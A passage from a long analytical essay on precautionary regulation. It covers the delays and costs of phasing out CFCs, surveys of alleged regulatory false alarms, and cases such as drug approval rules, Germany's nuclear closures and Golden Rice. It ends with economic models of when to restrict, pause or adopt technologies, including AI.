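The limits on CFCs were late relative to the 1974 warning. The treaty came 13 years after it, the first limit took effect after 15 years, and production in developed countries ended after 22. CFCs accumulated throughout. The treaty still came before proof that CFCs had damaged the ozone layer, but only by months.

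It makes more sense to judge the decisions separately. The American spray-can ban was prompt. The European Community's failure to match it was a clear mistake, because substitutes were already on sale and cheap. Refrigeration and electronics are harder cases, since nobody had good replacements in 1980 and the estimated losses were falling. Governments could still have capped production at its existing level, as the EPA proposed, and given companies a reason to keep looking for replacements. The 1987 treaty doesn't excuse their failure to do so, but it shows that governments can act on a well-supported theory before the damage confirms it.

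The CFC case is also weaker evidence for acting on suspicion alone than people who cite it sometimes suggest. By 1987 scientists had spent 13 years testing the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. They agreed on its basic chemistry, though they still disagreed about what was causing the ozone loss over Antarctica.

### A world without controls

The most dramatic estimates compare the real world with one in which nobody ever limited CFCs. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated the atmosphere with production of ozone-depleting substances growing by 3 per cent a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065.

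In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years. Stronger upward air currents had cooled the region until it had the same kind of surface chemistry as the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes. Ozone normally averages about 300 Dobson units worldwide, so a 67 per cent loss would leave a global average of about 100, close to the 105 units that NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, measured over the South Pole on the worst day of 2026.

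*It's official*, a review of the study on a geoscience blog, points out that the model was simplified. The model did not include the effect of CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, on sea temperatures, or the chemical effects of extra ultraviolet light in the lower atmosphere. A bigger problem is the assumption that companies would keep expanding production for 80 years even as people sunburned more easily. The ozone hole would have alarmed governments even if they had not signed a treaty in 1987. The results for 2065 therefore describe the size of the hazard but exaggerate what the treaty prevented.

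*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) avoided much of this difficulty by stopping its simulation at 2013. The simulation used the actual weather of each year and changed only the chemicals. Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013, and the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have opened a deep hole there too. Ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, would have more than doubled to about 15 per cent.

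Strong ultraviolet light stunts many plants, so they absorb less carbon dioxide. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. That would be enough to warm the planet by 0.5 to 1 °C on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves. The range is wide because researchers know little about how whole forests respond to ultraviolet light far above any natural level.

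The EPA estimated in 2020 that the strengthened treaty would prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million deaths from it and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol*, a 1997 study for Canada's environment ministry, estimated that only about 20 million skin cancers would be avoided worldwide. But it covered only the years to 2060, while the EPA included the full lifetimes of people born as late as 2100. Most of the EPA's total therefore comes from distant years, when it is least plausible that CFC use would still have been growing without controls.

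### Acting ten years sooner

None of these figures measures the harm the delay caused. Measuring it would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if governments had signed the same treaty in about 1977. No prominent study has modelled that scenario directly, but *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (Slaper, Velders and colleagues, 1996) provides a starting point. It linked emissions to ozone, ozone to ultraviolet light, and ultraviolet light to skin cancer, allowing for the decades that a tumour takes to develop.

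| Scenario | Effect on skin cancer rates |
|---|---|
| No limits | Quadruple by 2100 |
| Montreal limits of 1987 | Double by 2100 |
| Copenhagen limits of 1992 | Rise by almost 10% in about 2060, then fall |

The rise of almost 10 per cent remained even under the strictest limits, so it is the most that earlier action could have prevented. At its peak, it amounts to tens of thousands of extra cases a year in the United States alone, far more than the "some thousands" that the European Environment Agency expected over 50 years.

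Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere rose above their 1980 level for about 20 years and peaked in around 2000. If every step to limit them had come ten years sooner, they would have peaked in about 1990. As a rough estimate, if the rise was steady, their excess over the 1980 level would have been about half as large, and the extra skin cancer would have been roughly 5 per cent instead of 10. The reduction might have been larger, because growth was fastest in the 1980s. The delay therefore caused serious harm, but the harm was small compared with the quadrupling that governments avoided by acting when they did.

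Earlier action would also have shortened the recovery, because these gases leave the atmosphere far more slowly than they built up. By 2025 their level over Antarctica had fallen only about a third of the way back from the peak, according to the UN weather agency's report *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. At that pace, clearing half the excess would take nearly 40 years. If the gases had peaked in 1990, the Antarctic would be close to its 1980 condition by now, about 40 years ahead of the current forecast.

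This assumes that a full phase-out was possible in the 1980s, which is doubtful for refrigerators and air conditioners. A worldwide ban on CFC sprays and a cap on other uses would have been much easier and achieved a good part of the saving.

### What replacing CFCs cost

In the mid-1980s the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an American industry group, warned that $135 billion worth of equipment depended on CFCs. That figure was a poor guide to the cost of a phase-out, because owners could keep their refrigerators until they wore out and refill them with recycled gas. Software companies made a similar mistake when they counted all the revenue "at risk" from encryption controls.

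Forecasts of the cost of cutting CFCs were also too high. Hodges (1997) reports in *Falling Prices* that the EPA estimated in 1988 that halving the country's CFC use over ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram avoided. By 1993 the estimate had fallen to $2.45, although the goal had become a complete phase-out by 1996. Car makers said in 1993 that new air conditioning would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but by 1997 the actual increase was $40 to $400. Hodges was writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, to show that such forecasts are usually too high, so these examples may favour that conclusion.

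Costs fell partly because many users found they did not need a similar chemical to replace CFCs. Electronics companies had thought CFC solvents were essential, but several learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them so neatly that they needed no cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million on solvents and waste disposal. Congress also taxed CFCs from 1990, which made recycling and substitutes more attractive. But the transition also led to smuggling of cheap CFCs into the United States for drivers with old air conditioners.

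The American government had good reason to limit CFCs even if other countries did not. According to Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the EPA estimated at the time of the treaty that it would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,363 billion. Nearly all of that came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them in the distant future, so the totals depend heavily on the discount rate. But the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the costs even if the EPA had overstated those benefits fiftyfold.

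The Canadian study's worldwide estimate was more modest. It estimated costs of $235 billion up to 2060, against benefits of $459 billion from less damage to crops, fisheries and materials. It did not put a price on the lives saved, so the full benefits would be larger.

### Why companies and countries went along

Only a couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Officials could monitor a few factories much more easily than millions of refrigerators, which has interested people who study the supply of AI chips. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company told the US government in 1986 that it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Once limits looked likely, the big producers wanted the same rules for their foreign competitors and stood to profit from selling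 the replacements.

A company that had invested only in CFCs would have had less reason to cooperate. The Ethyl Corporation, which depended much more heavily on its lead additive, went to court to fight the American phase-down of lead in gasoline.

Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later could not export CFCs to them or buy their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. A country that refused to join would have lost its suppliers and many of its customers. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

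The treaty worked better than even some experts expected. Richard Stolarski, a NASA scientist and early expert on chlorine and ozone, told the NASA Earth Observatory that he had doubted it but had been "pretty naive about the politics".

The first replacements for CFCs, called HCFCs, still damage ozone, though much less. The HFCs that followed do not, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs under the Kigali Amendment, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Replacing CFCs with HFCs was still better than keeping CFCs, because CFCs also warm the climate strongly.

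### The ozone layer in 2026

The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The main report of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year.

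The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The Antarctic ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres during the peak season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and a NASA scientist estimated that it would have been roughly 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

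Scientists therefore look for the pattern of recovery across many years, seasons and altitudes. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compared satellite records with the pattern that models predict from falling levels of ozone-depleting substances. The two matched, and natural variation was very unlikely to have produced the match.

The ozone layer could still take longer to recover than the 2022 assessment projected. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of these materials would escape into the air, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), but the real losses are larger. Together with debris from spacecraft, these losses could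 delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

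## How often do restrictions turn out to be unnecessary?

Of the four technologies, only recombinant DNA faced restrictions against a danger that proved close to nil. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, especially when all four are famous. The two largest attempts to collect a wider sample both concern health and the environment, and they also have problems.

### Collecting alleged false alarms

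The European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons* volumes contain 34 case studies. According to the agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five describe precautionary action: Europe's ban on hormones in cattle feed, its rules on genetically modified crops, a belated ban on some antibiotics in animal feed, and two French bans, one on a toxic boat paint and one on a pesticide. Most of the others describe warnings that officials ignored. The editors chose them for that reason, so the ratio of 29 to five is weak evidence of how often governments err in each direction. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but considered none of their suggestions suitable.

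Critics of regulation had published long lists of such examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, set out to check them. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false positives. Most came from four works, including one published by the Cato Institute and one by the American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against what it considers unfounded scares.

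For each case, the researchers looked first for a conclusion from an international body such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then for one from a national agency, and only then at journal articles. Their strict definition of a false positive required at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk was absent, so a case usually did not qualify if expert panels disagreed. The restriction could be as mild as a warning label.

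Hansen and Tickner published the full list in 2013, and it divides as follows.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no rule | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
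| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

In the "too narrow" cases, critics had dismissed one danger but overlooked others, such as nuclear waste. In the trade-offs, removing one risk could create another. Nitrites in bacon can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, so in 1978 American regulators reduced the permitted amount instead of banning them.

Ozone depletion is on the list because a 1994 book had dismissed it as a scare, but the researchers classed it as a real risk. Leaded petrol, recombinant DNA and encryption are missing. Encryption was outside the study's subject, and few people now call the limits on lead a false alarm. The omission of recombinant DNA is more surprising, because the NIH guidelines of 1976 would have been a strong candidate for a false positive, at least for work with the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12. The search may therefore have missed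 other false positives too.

### The four that qualified

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country and later explained, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came, but federal and state agencies had spent more than $120 million, and lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but senior officials thought distributing it then would take too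 long.

The other three did less damage. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that causes the cancer in rats does not appear to operate in people.

Irradiation kills germs in food with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for a few foods in 1963, but withdrew permission for canned bacon in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The FDA gave no further approvals until the 1980s, after a WHO review found moderate doses safe. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

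The fourth case was southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that had ruined much of the American corn crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture decided on extra planting for 1971 in case the blight returned. It did, but it caused far less harm, probably because of the weather.

The vaccination campaign and the extra corn did not restrict any technology. Of the 88 cases, that leaves two unnecessary restrictions, one of which was a labeling requirement.

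### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to check the record but argued that the researchers had called many uncertain risks "real". For example, they treated deliberately cautious upper limits as actual values, and they counted assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. By these standards, even a non-existent danger could count as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

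The objection has force because the two tests were unequal. The researchers classed a case as a false positive only if they had high confidence that there was no risk, but they classed it as a real risk if there was merely evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it. Their list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe. Some errors go the other way, such as leaving mad cow disease undecided when the European Environment Agency's own volumes treat it as a known hazard.

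Hansen and colleagues published a response in the same issue of the journal. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner conceded that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and said they had set out their method so that anyone could repeat the exercise. They remained confident in the main result because they had examined so many cases. That is a weak defence against Cox's criticism, because a large sample doesn't correct a biased test.

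A better check is to see how far the result moves under other ways of counting.

| Way of counting | False positives | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Without the 11 alarms that led to no rule | 4 | 77 | 5% |
| Also without the 32 undecided cases | 4 | 45 | 9% |
| Only cases classed as real or false | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Undecided cases counted as false positives | 36 | 77 | 47% |

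The last figure is too high, because some of the undecided alarms will prove real and others, such as a supposed link between night lights and leukaemia, led to few rules, if any. But the published 5 per cent depends heavily on how the undecided cases are resolved. Cox's point about the "real" risks also matters, because if seven of those 28 turned out not to exist, the share among settled cases would rise from 13 to 34 per cent.

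These percentages measure how often allegations of a false alarm are confirmed, not how often restrictions prove unnecessary. All 88 cases are allegations, and many thousands of health and environmental rules have never attracted one. A low percentage means that people who allege a false alarm, as often happens in debates on regulation, are usually wrong or premature. It does not support Hansen and Tickner's claim that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", because they did not count false negatives in the same way.

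### Costs outside the definition

The definition depends only on whether a risk existed, so it leaves out rules that addressed a real risk but cost far more than they saved. Acid rain, for example, counted as a real risk because a federal research programme had found damage to some sensitive spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. A rule that protected only those trees at vast expense would also have counted as addressing a real risk.

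The method also misses most late approvals and products that companies abandoned. Food irradiation is an exception, because the FDA's main failing there was withholding permission. The researchers did not search the history of medicines for similar delays.

Hansen and Tickner considered whether false positives hold back innovation, and argue that the four cases encouraged it. The swine flu campaign, for instance, led to a national system for monitoring disease. Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, likewise argue that precaution does not necessarily reduce innovation. This is probably true of some rules, but nobody can list the inventions that a rule prevented the way they can list those it prompted.

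Refusing a technology can also expose people to the risks of whatever they use in its place. Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Three well-known studies try to measure the harm that caution has done in this way, but none of the cases they examine would count as a false positive.

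### New drugs after thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for morning sickness around 1960. It caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies, nearly all of them outside the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Congress responded to the disaster in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended the automatic approval of drugs that the FDA did not object to in time.

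The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 what the new law had cost. He used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without it, and used sales to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. The number of new chemical compounds reaching the American market fell from an average of 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in a libertarian magazine, reports a net loss of $300 million to $400 million a year from sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. Peltzman also found that the law had not made ineffective drugs less common.

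The calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the earlier pace would have continued without the law. Companies may already have found the easier drugs, and thalidomide would have made doctors and manufacturers more careful anyway. The second is that sales measure how much good a drug does, but doctors could not easily tell which drugs worked, which was part of the reason Congress passed the law.

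Thalidomide harmed several thousand children in West Germany, which had less than a third of America's population, so a full American launch could have harmed 10,000 or more. If the 1962 law prevented one disaster of that size every ten years, the loss Peltzman estimated would come to $300,000 to $400,000 per child in the dollars of the time, which many people would think worth paying.

But Kelsey had blocked thalidomide under the older law. The disaster is strong evidence for checking that a drug is safe before it goes on sale, and much weaker evidence for making companies prove that it works, a requirement that critics blamed for much of the later delay. A legislator could therefore accept both Peltzman's study and the evidence from thalidomide, and keep only the safety check.

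More recent evidence also suggests that some of the FDA's caution does considerable harm. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan studied two occasions when the agency made approval easier. After it lowered the barriers for generic drugs in 2017, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, and these benefits outweighed a loss of innovation. The faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had far larger benefits. But that was an emergency in which every month of delay was unusually harmful, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary drugs.

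### Germany's nuclear reactors

After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the German government immediately closed almost half of the country's nuclear reactors and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper estimated the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by coal pollution.

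In an earlier draft, a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had estimated a much higher cost of about $12 billion a year, and many people still repeat that figure. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on an economics blog, quotes the draft's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Those deaths made up over 70 per cent of the total cost, which implies a value of nearly $8 million per death. The total would have been lower if the researchers had valued years of life instead, because air pollution mostly kills older people. Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power, a benefit that an hourly comparison of power plants could easily miss.

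Even so, the closures are hard to justify on cost. Suppose that an accident like Fukushima would cost €200 billion, and that Germany closed ten reactors in the period. To justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have had to prevent one such accident every 25 to 67 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for more than 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale. That is about one per 7,000 reactor-years, or one every 700 years for ten reactors. The German reactors would have had to be at least ten times as dangerous as the historical average, and there is little reason to think they were.

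Hansen and Tickner had a good answer to critics who blamed excessive fear for the decline of US nuclear power. Utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. That answer doesn't apply to Germany, which closed working reactors after paying to build them. Even so, the survey's definition would not allow the German closures to count as a false positive, however many people died from coal smoke, because nuclear accidents are a real risk.

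### Golden Rice

More than 125 million children under five lack enough vitamin A, and between 250,000 and 500,000 of them go blind every year. Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop intended to help, has two added genes that make its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists had a prototype by 1999, but no country had approved it for farmers to grow by the time the best-known estimate of the harm from the delay was made.

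*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) models the Indian government's choice between approving Golden Rice at once and waiting for more information about its possible drawbacks. The model assumes that farmers would adopt the rice slowly at first and then faster, and that some of the health gains would be irreversible because the blindness it prevents is permanent. Since India had not approved the rice, the researchers inferred that its government must have seen drawbacks large enough to justify waiting, which they calculated at no less than $199 million a year. They estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay.

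The $199 million measures how much weight the government would have had to give to objections, including political pressure. It is not evidence that the rice had drawbacks on that scale. The researchers cite reviews that found no harm to human health from genetically modified crops, but those crops are among the undecided cases in the 88-case survey.

Critics objected mainly to the model's assumption that farmers could have had the rice in 2002, when breeders had only early versions. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected that date and that regulation itself had slowed the breeding. Approval applied to one genetic insertion, so breeders had to cross that version into local varieties one after another instead of developing several in parallel.

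The reply is partly convincing. Regulation probably did slow the work, but the breeders' forecast may have been too optimistic, as forecasts for new products often are. Versions of the rice contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and the later ones contain more, so rice available in 2002 might have done much less good. If the rice had been ready in 2008, the estimated loss over the decade would fall by more than 60 per cent, because few farmers would have adopted it in the remaining four years.

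A second objection is that supplements, fortified food and better diets could do the same job. The Philippines did reduce vitamin A deficiency by other means. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the problem persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where such programmes have been available for years. That seems a fair answer for India. Even so, the estimate needs a much wider range than people usually give it. The Scientific American opinion piece *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, for example, repeats it as exactly 1,424,000 life-years.

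The Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

### Why both kinds of mistake are hard to count

A restriction can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would prove it unnecessary, because a product that nobody may use never builds up a record of safe use. Gene splicing did build up such a record, because most of the research continued under the rules and thousands of laboratories found no harm. A drug that a company abandoned in 1965 has no such record, which is one reason Peltzman had to estimate the value of missing drugs from the sales of existing ones.

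Restrictions that work can also look unnecessary afterwards. If American cities had kept their bans on leaded petrol after 1925 and other governments had copied them, Patterson and Needleman would have found far less lead in people's bodies, and historians might now describe the bans as a panic over accidents in a few factories. Some of the 88 accusations could have arisen this way.

Harmful products have a better chance of being noticed, because their victims accumulate and doctors eventually study them, but researchers have to look for the harm. Over two decades, the European Union spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and only about 3 per cent of it went to investigating possible hazards, according to the European Environment Agency. Without such research, there may be no early warning of a harm, and the failure to restrict the product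 would then not be counted as a false negative.

The people who compile the examples usually have a view as well. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some companies and think tanks allege over-regulation as a deliberate strategy, and leaked industry documents support that suspicion. Their chapter appeared in a volume about warnings that governments had ignored. Economists who write about delays in drug approval choose drugs that turned out to work, and defenders of the FDA begin with thalidomide.

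A fairer count would start with every restriction that one government imposed in a given year and follow each for 20 years, whether or not anyone complained. Researchers would also need a list of the warnings that the same government received that year and did not act on. Many cases would still be undecided, but researchers would not have chosen them by their outcomes.

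## When does theory say to act before the evidence is in?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often restrictions prove unnecessary, but a government can still work out how sure it needs to be before it acts. That depends on how bad each mistake would be and on whether anyone would learn anything by waiting. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1970s, at first for decisions about wild land, and several have recently applied such models to AI.

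### The break-even probability

Let E be the cost of restricting a technology that turns out to be harmless, and L the cost of failing to restrict one that turns out to be harmful. If p is the probability that it is harmful, restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pL. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

p > E / (E + L).

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the break-even probability is 50 per cent. If L is ten times E, it falls to about 9 per cent, and if L is a hundred times E, to about 1 per cent.

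By the same formula, an official who insists on being 95 per cent sure of harm before acting is behaving as if a needless restriction were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. British ministers came close to this when they demanded proof that lead in petrol was harmful.

Starting the American phase-down of leaded petrol ten years earlier would have cost roughly $60 billion and prevented at least $500 billion of harm. E is $60 billion, L is the remaining $440 billion, and the break-even probability is 12 per cent. With the most pessimistic figures, a cost of $170 billion and a benefit of $250 billion, the break-even probability rises to 68 per cent. Henderson's warning in 1925 might have justified action at a threshold of 12 per cent, but not at 68 per cent.

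The formula assumes that a restriction prevents all of the harm. If the phase-down had prevented only half of it, the break-even probability would have doubled to 24 per cent. This assumption matters for technologies like encryption, which people can copy or buy elsewhere. The formula also treats the decision as final, which it rarely is.

### When a pause beats both a ban and no action

Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for ten years. There is a 15 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it will do $500 billion of irreversible damage. For simplicity, a dollar counts the same in every year.

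A ban wastes $100 billion if the technology is safe, and releasing it loses a net $400 billion if it is dangerous, so the two options break even when the probability of danger is 20 per cent. By this formula, the government should release the technology if the probability is 15 per cent. But it could also pause the technology for two years while scientists test it, and then decide.

| Policy | Result if safe ($bn) | Result if dangerous ($bn) | Expected result ($bn) |
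|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for all ten years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 100 | −400 | 25 |
| Pause two years; tests reveal any danger | 80 | 0 | 68 |
| Pause two years; tests reveal nothing either way; release | 80 | −420 | 5 |

A pause that settles whether the technology is dangerous is by far the best choice. It gives up two years of benefits but removes the risk of the large loss. It is better than immediate release if the probability of danger is above about 5 per cent, whereas without the chance to learn, a restriction would be justified only above 20 per cent.

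A pause that produces no new evidence is worse than immediate release. A pause is worthwhile here only if the tests have at least about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real danger. Governments that pause a technology therefore also have to organise the research, which the NIH was slow to do after the 1974 moratorium.

The result changes again if the harm is reversible. Suppose that a dangerous version does $50 billion of damage a year, that two years of use would reveal the problem, and that the damage stops when the government withdraws the product. Releasing the product and watching it closely then has an expected result of $73 billion, slightly better than the pause.

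### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the classic version of this argument in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Arrow and Fisher considered a wild area that could be developed. People can still build there later if they wait, but they cannot restore the wilderness once they have built on it. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they should therefore be slower to build than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, even if they do not mind taking risks.

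Economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In the example above, it is $63 billion, the difference in value between a pause that produces an answer and one that does not.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay a restriction, because some of the money spent complying with it can't be recovered. A power company that has installed equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) included both irreversible damage and unrecoverable policy costs in one model. According to the economist Charles Sims, the policy costs often have the larger effect in environmental problems.

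Lost benefits can also be permanent. A child who goes blind while regulators consider Golden Rice does not regain her sight when they approve it. A long pause might also reduce later benefits by scattering the engineers who know how to build the technology. If it cut them from $80 billion to $40 billion in the example, pausing would still be worth $34 billion, compared with $25 billion for immediate release. Immediate release would be better if the later benefits fell below about $29 billion.

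Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that almost any loss is irreversible in some sense, because nobody can get the time back. A more useful test is how hard each mistake would be to undo. By that test, the 40-bit limit on exported encryption was a poor restriction, because its effects lasted long after it was lifted.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the mathematical result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but can also fail when people are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another. They may then prefer to take the benefits now, even though they would learn something by waiting.

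### If people learn by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. In their numerical example, the probability that it will is initially 20 per cent, and the disaster, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back, and they suffer continuing damage worth between one and five times what they produce. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

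The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

The model implies that a better technology should spread more slowly, which seems odd. One reason is that it assumes damage grows with the technology's capabilities. The other is that growth of 3.8 per cent a year nearly cancels the 4 per cent discount rate, so the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The loss from a few years' delay is therefore small compared with permanent damage.

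These periods of several decades depend heavily on the inputs. With the lower growth figure, no sector adopts for about 18 years under the model's formula. But the new technology starts out no better than the old one and is only about 11 per cent better by then, so society loses little by waiting. A technology that was far more productive from the start would justify earlier adoption.

If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulators can prevent misuse, or if early use teaches people how to use the technology safely. Their main model excludes the second possibility by assuming that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Without regulation, companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

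### If people learn by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reverses the assumption about learning by making it depend on use. In the paper's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so nothing is learned without use, and full use reveals whether the technology is harmful.

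Let b be the benefit from full use in each period, d the harm if the technology is dangerous, μ the probability of danger, and δ the weight given to the second period. If people can stop using the technology later, full use is worth trying when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0.

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period, and the third is the benefit of continuing if no harm has appeared. Rearranging gives the highest acceptable probability of danger, (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its algebra gives a plus.) If the harm is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9, the technology is worth trying at any probability of danger up to 39 per cent. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 25 per cent.

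Gans then compares how learning changes first-period adoption in different cases. An optimist here is someone who, before any learning, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower for optimists; can be faster for pessimists |
| By waiting | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

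The chance to learn more is a good reason to delay a technology only when adopting it is hard to reverse. If adoption is reversible and people can learn about the technology only by using it, delay only postpones that learning.

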